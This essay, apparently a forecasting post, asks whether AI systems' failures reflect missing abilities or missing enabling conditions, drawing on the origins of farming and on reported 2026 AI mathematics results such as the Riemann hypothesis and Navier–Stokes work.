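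Some useful changes are simple. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again and sent little more than encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". Claude then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie where the hypothesis predicts, from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent.

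The same model failed and then succeeded, so new training cannot explain the difference, though luck and extra work might. Only two of the 60 copies developed the main ideas, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed.

Before-and-after comparisons are rarely this clean, because developers train models for the tools and scaffolds those models will use. Ability and setting therefore change together, and nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed. OpenAI, for example, moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model while they were working on the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem.

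### Farmers changed their surroundings too

Niche construction occurs when living things alter their surroundings and so change how natural selection acts on them and on other species. In *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture*, O'Brien and Laland (2012) apply the idea to farming. People who made clothes and shelters had less need for bodies that could withstand cold. Dairy herding gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, so the genes for digesting it spread. In West Africa, farmers who cleared forest created pools where malaria mosquitoes bred, which favoured the sickle-cell gene because one copy protects against malaria.

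Later generations inherit these altered surroundings, a process O'Brien and Laland call ecological inheritance. A child born in a farming village inherited cleared fields, stored grain and a herd without having any gene for making them.

So for farmers, too, ability and setting came to change together. This narrows the difference from AI, but only for the period after farming began. Nobody in the ice age could steady the climate or put more carbon dioxide in the air. Farmers also took thousands of years to adapt genetically to drinking milk, while a developer can retrain a model in weeks. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) suggests training models on successful runs of a mathematical scaffold, which could give the next model some of the ability that the current one gets from the scaffold.

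Niche construction also makes the comparison closer if the start of farming depended on villages and grain stores than if it depended on the climate. People built villages and grain stores themselves, and each generation could improve them, much as engineers improve a model's scaffold.

The rate condition failed in the ice age because the surroundings changed too fast, but in AI it may fail because the model changes too fast.

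### The abilities that never existed

Hindsight makes hidden abilities look more common than they are. Farming features in this argument because people eventually farmed, and writers rarely discuss the things ice-age people couldn't have done in any climate.

Suppose models fail 1,000 tasks but could do 50 of them with a better setting. If engineers find the right setting for 40 of those, there will be 40 stories about hidden ability and none about the 950 tasks that no setting would have helped with. Someone who read only the stories would conclude that models usually have the ability to do the tasks they fail, when in this example they have it for only 5 percent.

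Reports of AI mathematics have the same bias. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's large release of results on 6 October is a partial exception. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9 percent. The model fully solved 63 percent of those, or about 6 percent of the original list. That is extraordinary for mathematics, but the model left most of the problems unsolved.

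### Pope's objection and the second jump

Some AI researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which the abilities of AI systems suddenly start growing much faster. They often cite human evolution, in which one species of ape rather abruptly took over the planet. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans' rapid rise had a cause that doesn't apply to AI.

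When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and only small genetic changes carry over. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion per generation, compared with one round of natural selection. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution (1.2 billion divided by 10,000). So once our ancestors could pass on knowledge, they were bound to advance rapidly.

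Developers put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on that scale. Each new model also uses much more computing than the last, so even reusing all of the old model's training would add comparatively little. Pope therefore sees no latent capability in AI comparable to what culture released in humans. Pope thinks AI progress could still speed up quickly if models do AI research or gather their own training data, but expects a smaller jump than the human one.

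One reader replied that human capability jumped twice. The second jump, farming and everything that followed, happened among people who already had culture. At Blombos Cave, people were engraving ochre some 60,000 years before anyone farmed. Gaining the ability to pass on knowledge therefore can't explain the second jump, so the reader suspected that jumps have more to do with the general nature of intelligence and that AI might have them too.

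The reply is right that Pope's mechanism doesn't explain the timing of farming, but it doesn't follow that intelligence tends to jump. If a steadier climate set off the second jump, that jump had a cause just as specific as the first. The second jump was also slow by human standards, since the 4,000 years from the first Natufian villages to tilled fields span 200 of Pope's 20-year generations.

Pope proposes that forecasts about AI should ignore a past jump if we understand what caused it and that cause is absent from AI. Critics consider this too strict because it would rule out most comparisons with history. Part of the farming comparison still holds under Pope's rule, because some practices in AI also take longer to develop than the conditions for them last.

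Since Pope wrote, AI has also developed a small version of the waste of learning that culture overcame. An agent may work on a problem for hours, learn which approaches fail, and lose all of it when the session ends. Scaffolds that save notes for the next session preserve some of this learning, as culture did for people on a much larger scale. The gains have been large on some tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, but far below a factor of 100,000.

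### How to tell a missing condition from a missing ability

The two explanations predict different results when people test old and new models in both old and new settings. If a shared condition was missing, its arrival should help old models and rival companies' models as well as the newest one. If the ability was missing, old models should keep failing in the new setting, and the new model should succeed even in the old setting.

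Old models provide a better test than new ones. Rival companies train their models in similar ways, so their new models could gain the same ability at about the same time without any change in outside conditions, much as shared ancestry might have brought separate peoples to the same level together. An old model's parameters stay fixed, so any ability it gains in a new setting comes from the setting. Running it there is like moving a band of people from 125,000 years ago into the Holocene, which archaeologists cannot do.

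A third possible result is that neither the new model nor the new setting is enough alone. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are a good test of these predictions because they came quickly and from more than one company. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI models, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the burst from May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, to 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

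| Result in 2026 | Model | How people used it | What probably made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor Erdős problems (January) | GPT-5.2 Pro | On a public list of neglected problems | Partly that somebody asked |
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mathematicians simplified its argument afterwards | New model, though an older one later came close |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Claude Fable 5 | With an encouraging prompt | Unclear |
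| Ten problems (August) | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | At low cost | New model |
| Zeros of the Riemann function (August) | Unreleased Claude | Second attempt, with about 60 copies | Both |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (August) | Claude | New scaffold, many agents, eleven days | Setting, at least in part |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Unreleased OpenAI model, updated midway | About 10,000 agents at once | Impossible to separate |
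| 372 results (October) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly one agent and one prompt | New model |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Unreleased Claude models | With a mathematician's guidance | Both |

The January results show how much can depend on somebody asking the question. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems changed from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025, some because people found solutions in older papers. Mathematicians had forgotten many of the others until the site made them popular. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the January problems as low-hanging fruit. One had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for choosing olympiad contestants. For problems like these, being listed on the site was an enabling condition.

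The harder results depend more on new models. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting Erdős problems still open in August and gave five models the same scaffold and $300 for each problem. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

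Repeated attempts make it unlikely that Astra's score of two against zero was luck, though the score alone could easily have been. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. With a 31 percent chance of success on each attempt, they would have failed all eight only about 5 percent of the time. The scaffold also let the models use helpers, a memory and 476,000 mathematics papers, but on a related test these extras had made no difference compared with a simple ReAct loop.

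With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five out of 68. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the original test. They did not give the older models larger budgets and more attempts, so the experiment doesn't show what those models could have done with them. Some failures may also have come from trouble writing proofs in Lean rather than finding them.

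OpenAI's ten results in August fit the same pattern. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the 372 results in October came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues put the average cost per result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. That setting was not new, since anyone could have spent a few hundred dollars running an older model on one prompt. Running an older model on the same 4,000 problems would make the comparison much stronger.

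### An older model comes close

The best evidence for a missing condition concerns the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with many more pairs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof that people have checked, and notes that it relies crucially on ideas that one can trace, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians.

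Lin and colleagues then gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, without internet access. Their scaffold, Stellar Colosseum, has many copies of a model propose strategies and look for flaws in each other's work. It starts building a proof only when one strategy looks solid, and it keeps a record of useful results and failed approaches. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution.

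If Gemini could do this, the newest model wasn't strictly necessary. But Lin and colleagues describe a draft that pursues the result, not a checked proof. They also chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they knew that the conjecture was false and that a model could find out why. This is also only one problem, and researchers are more likely to publish a case where the scaffold worked than one where it didn't.

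A broader test supports them. On 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3 percent by itself and 54 percent with the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Pro, at maximum effort, proved 68 percent without the scaffold. The scaffold closed 63 percent of the gap between the two models (23.7 of 37.7 points). An automated grader marked the proofs, and the test is weaker evidence about unsolved problems because researchers had already proved all of these theorems.

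### Ideas as a shared condition

For the most famous problems, models and settings both changed, and other people's ideas also helped. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The company used a model it considers much more capable than Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars. Nearly 100 agents first settled a simpler question about fluids without friction. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on the main problem and also passed useful findings between groups. The proof came after 88 hours.

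Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced related results 12 hours before OpenAI did. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a recent strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. A published idea can help every company's models at once, so it is the closest parallel in these cases to the end of the ice age. But both teams also had very new models, so the timing doesn't show that the idea was the last thing they needed.

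The Riemann proof also built on other work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and reaches the proof on 16 November. Alpöge chose two ideas to combine and found the right place to apply them, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A model without that guidance might have taken much longer or failed. A mathematician working with an older model might also have failed, but nobody has tried this.

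In smaller cases, it is just as hard to separate a model's capability from the conditions that enabled its use. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic adds that the prompt included encouragement like Sumner's. People had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but Anthropic used a new scaffold to have Claude write a version of the proof that a computer could check, and people wrote none of the mathematics in that version.

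The cases suggest that new models were the main cause of the results, and that scaffolds, money and human ideas helped the models achieve more. The older Gemini model's draft is the main reason to think that settings may have mattered more than this.

### Why steady progress can look like a burst

Results can come in a burst even if neither models nor settings change suddenly. Suppose models gain one point of mathematical ability a month, and people have already solved nearly every problem below level 60. If models are now at level 40, they will solve almost no open problems for the next 20 months, even though their exam scores keep rising. Then they will pass level 60 and begin to solve many, because problems slightly too hard for people have been accumulating for decades.

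The record roughly fits this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Models solved minor research problems in January 2026 and major ones from May. Meanwhile, METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but that the speedup is hard to measure. In some areas, the number of new papers has doubled in under a year, but this is weak evidence of their value. Part of the burst comes from companies deciding to try thousands of problems.

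A slow build-up may explain the timing of AI advances better than it explains the timing of farming. It is hard to see why slow processes on separate continents would finish so close together. AI companies, however, share methods, published research and even rumours, so it is not surprising when their models reach the same level within months.

### What a forecaster can use

The late origin of farming gives forecasters good reason not to treat the long absence of a behavior as proof of inability. It also suggests asking whether the right conditions have ever lasted long enough for anyone to learn to use them. Even after a condition arrives, the behavior may be delayed, as in Southwest Asia, where more than a thousand years passed between the end of the ice age and the first tilled fields.

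Forecasters can't use the comparison to estimate how much ability a particular model has in reserve, or when somebody will bring it out. It would have given them as much reason for optimism about a problem that AI will never solve as about the Riemann hypothesis, where they badly underestimated AI's chances. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

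After the proof, some people may have overcorrected. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, betting market estimates of the chance that someone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent within a week. (The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but attributes part of the rise to 5 percent having been too low.

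Better forecasts would need evidence from the models themselves. Researchers could test Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Stellar Colosseum scaffold on the problems that OpenAI's model solved in October, without internet access and with the same budget for each. If the older model solved a large share, the scaffold would have been the missing condition for many of them, and other old models would be worth retesting. If it solved almost none, forecasters would do better to watch for new models than new scaffolds.
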